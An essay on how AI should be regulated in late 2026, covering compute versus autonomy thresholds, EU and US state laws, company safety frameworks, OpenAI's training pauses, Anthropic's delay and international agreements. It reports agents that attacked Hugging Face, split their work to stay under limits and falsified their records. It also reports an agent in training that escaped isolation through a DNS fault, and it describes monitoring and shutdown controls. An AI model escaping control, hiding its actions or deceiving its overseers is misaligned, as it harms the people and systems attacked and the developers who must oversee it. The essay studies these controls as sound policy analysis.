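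### Why computing power is a poor proxy for agency

*Position* argues that training computation is a poor guide to what an agent can do when its abilities come mainly from computation at the time of use. It proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate, as measured by their sequences of actions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the objection, because its score rose after a change of settings, with no further training. A rule based on training computation would not capture that increase, or any tools and permissions that a developer adds later.

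A rule that counts each agent's autonomous actions separately can miss work divided among several agents. If the law required human approval after every 500 actions, a company could divide a project among 20 agents that each stop at 499, and together they would take nearly 10,000 actions without approval. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided their work in a similar way without anyone telling them to. Regulators would have to count the actions of cooperating agents together, which is possible only if somebody notices that they are cooperating.

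Outsiders can at least measure computing power. Large clusters need chips that suppliers can trace and electricity from an outside provider, whereas a company can change an agent's permissions in a minute without outsiders seeing it. Regulators therefore have to choose between a trigger they can verify and one that tracks the danger more closely. One reasonable compromise is to use computing power to decide which developers have to answer questions, and then ask them about their systems' autonomy and planning.

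### The law in December 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must assess and reduce the risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how, and companies can follow it to show that they comply.

The code treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each model, developers consider three sources of risk, which are its capabilities (such as acting autonomously, planning over long periods and learning new tasks), its propensities (such as power-seeking and resisting changes to its goals) and its affordances (such as access to tools and the amount of human oversight). Developers who follow the code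 must therefore examine generality, autonomy and planning in the same assessment. But the code doesn't set a level at which the combination becomes unacceptable. Each company sets its own limits, and the European Commission's AI Office judges whether they are adequate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

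The EU's rules also cover changes after training. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk.

In the United States, the first laws have come from states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Act's definition of catastrophic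 risk includes a model evading its developer's control if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage. Computation for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but new tools and permissions don't.

SB 53 largely holds companies to promises they write themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company in the top category. The Act is probably most useful for the information it produces, since a company that has published a promise can't drop it unnoticed.

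New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027. The most direct official advice on autonomy is the guidance on agentic AI that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies issued in May 2026. They advise organisations to give agents only the access they need, start with low-risk tasks and keep people involved in consequential decisions. The advice would have helped at OpenAI, where thousands of agents shared a login, but it is voluntary.

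| Measure | Trigger | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control | European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
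| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces |
| CISA and allied guidance | An organisation's use of AI agents | Advice on access, oversight and low-risk use | Nobody, as it is voluntary |

These laws would have been hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the EU's duties mainly concern models on the market. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. According to the framework, the company assesses systemic risk for models it has released and "in some cases" for internal models that might get around oversight.

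California's Act covers internal use, but an incident counts as a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. Another category of incident covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents falsified their records, so the attack might qualify, depending on how officials interpret that condition. The state relies on the developer to report what happened, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible.

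### Regulating uses instead of properties

Critics of rules based on a system's properties would rather regulate what people do with AI. A simple program that sets drug doses can kill someone, while a general, autonomous agent that plans well may only organise holidays. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks already understand the harms in their fields and can act without deciding what counts as a planner. This approach fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much of the danger depends on where people choose to use a system.

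Aguirre partly agrees, saying that an expert virology system should probably face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. His rule for the triple combination would not cover such a system, so these properties alone are not enough to decide which systems need more scrutiny.

But rules about uses depend on the system sticking to the use people chose for it. No regulator of hospitals or banks would have had a reason to inspect the cybersecurity test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Rules about uses are well suited to misuse and faulty products, but they offer less protection against a system that sets out to do something else. Governments can have both kinds of rule, as the EU does in its AI Act, which also has requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring.

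### Capability thresholds inside companies

Many AI companies have set their own rules in safety frameworks. A capability threshold in such a framework is a level of dangerous skill at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine companies' policies in 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

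OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the High threshold in a domain. If a model reaches the higher, Critical threshold, the company must also do this during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders, who also run the business that would lose money from a delay, make the final decision on whether to accept its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

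The thresholds apply to one domain at a time, but some of them take autonomy into account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Still, an agent that was moderately good at hacking, persuasion and long-term planning might not reach any threshold, although it could do more harm than an agent that was expert in only one of those skills.

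### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing model development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. According to SmarterX, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned training run while smaller runs continued. It expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour.

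A second pause followed an escape on 20 September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

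The company has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This wouldn't have helped much in September if most of the delay came from deciding what to do. Monitoring now also stops a research job automatically, without waiting for someone to decide, if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, according to 日本時事新聞, a model works in isolation without internet access, and OpenAI has groups of its strongest models try to break out. During internal deployment, staff use the model in their work, and it can reach the internet, the company's source code and internal messages. Isolation no longer protects these systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. External deployment brings many more users, some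 of whom will try to misuse the model, so the company adds tests and looks for abuse after release.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so greater access triggers a review, not just greater skill. This improves on thresholds that ignore what an agent can reach. It also lets OpenAI start research on a model before settling whether the model is aligned. The company says alignment alone can't yet prevent harm at that stage.

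OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. For a training run, one might cover isolation, monitoring and the results of attempts to break out. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Safety cases also depend on the quality of their evidence, and evaluation awareness makes test results weaker evidence than they look.

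Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has begun letting outside groups assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first. This is a real improvement, since they should see more than a visitor could in a few days. However, they still need OpenAI's invitation, which an inspector with legal powers would not.

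### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that work on risks could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

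Amodei considers a six-week delay to pretraining substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group's forecasters suspect this figure is slightly too low because of how their model works (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because research continues during the delay, and the company can use what its researchers have learned when pretraining begins.

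Anthropic could still use the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, and that work would be useful even if the next model arrived on almost the same day. But the estimate undermines any claim that the delay gives the rest of the world more time to prepare.

Anthropic's second measure is a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which the company won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that legislators start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

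| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model and assume that the wait applies to each new AI model, so they are not independent. A wait has more effect than the pretraining delay because it recurs with every generation, but its effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

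In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and AI at a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if no research takes place during them. He compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down slightly when one ought to stop.

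Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead, while Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small without stopping.

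### Cost, competition and antitrust law

OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that this will reduce profits, make it harder for new companies to enter the market and delay new agents. These drawbacks are real, but OpenAI estimates that such monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach of Hugging Face. Using 20 per cent doesn't seem unreasonable for a company whose agents can attack other firms.

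Competition is a harder problem. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a race at 2. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by slowing down together.

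Anthropic's delay shows that companies don't always behave this way. Amodei argues that visible caution can help a company recruit staff, which puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. These benefits may justify a six-week delay, but a company that stopped for two years would probably lose its lead and much of its influence.

OpenAI has proposed limits that several companies would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each successive level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass, and competitors are most likely to disagree over these details.

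An agreement between companies to delay their products could also break antitrust law, even if the aim is safety, because it deprives customers of choice. In a 1978 US Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence. Companies could still share safety research, but a private agreement to slow down would be legally risky without government approval.

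A law that set the pace for everyone would largely avoid both problems. Amodei wants one that includes risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period for automated research and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. It would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over the judgments involved, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules based on capability and four California bills, including one on independent safety assessment. For now, federal review is voluntary, and the government had not published its details by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

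### International efforts

A national law wouldn't bind developers in other countries, so governments face the same dilemma. It is harder to solve between them because no court can force a powerful state to keep its word. Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles, and said companies would need a credible way to prove that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few specifics and quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that the call to slow down was genuine.

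Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count. A training run is harder to see, but the data centre it runs in is visible, which is another reason to keep computing power in the rules despite its faults. Chips that report how much computation they have done could let each side check the other without seeing its models, but they couldn't show whether a permitted model was running as a supervised assistant or an autonomous agent.

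On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should also serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

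The first aim comes closest to the argument about compound risk, since it covers both alignment and human control, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute also said there was no reliable evidence that these methods would keep more capable systems safe (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). A treaty requiring developers to prove they were in control might therefore effectively ban the most capable agents, while one requiring only their best efforts might change very little.

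The compact has no thresholds or penalties yet. The institute plans to publish proposed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting could produce more consistent rules, but it leaves Britain without a dedicated law while other governments negotiate.

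The United States and China have also endorsed human control, in very general terms. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, so neither country has a text it could hold the other to. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.
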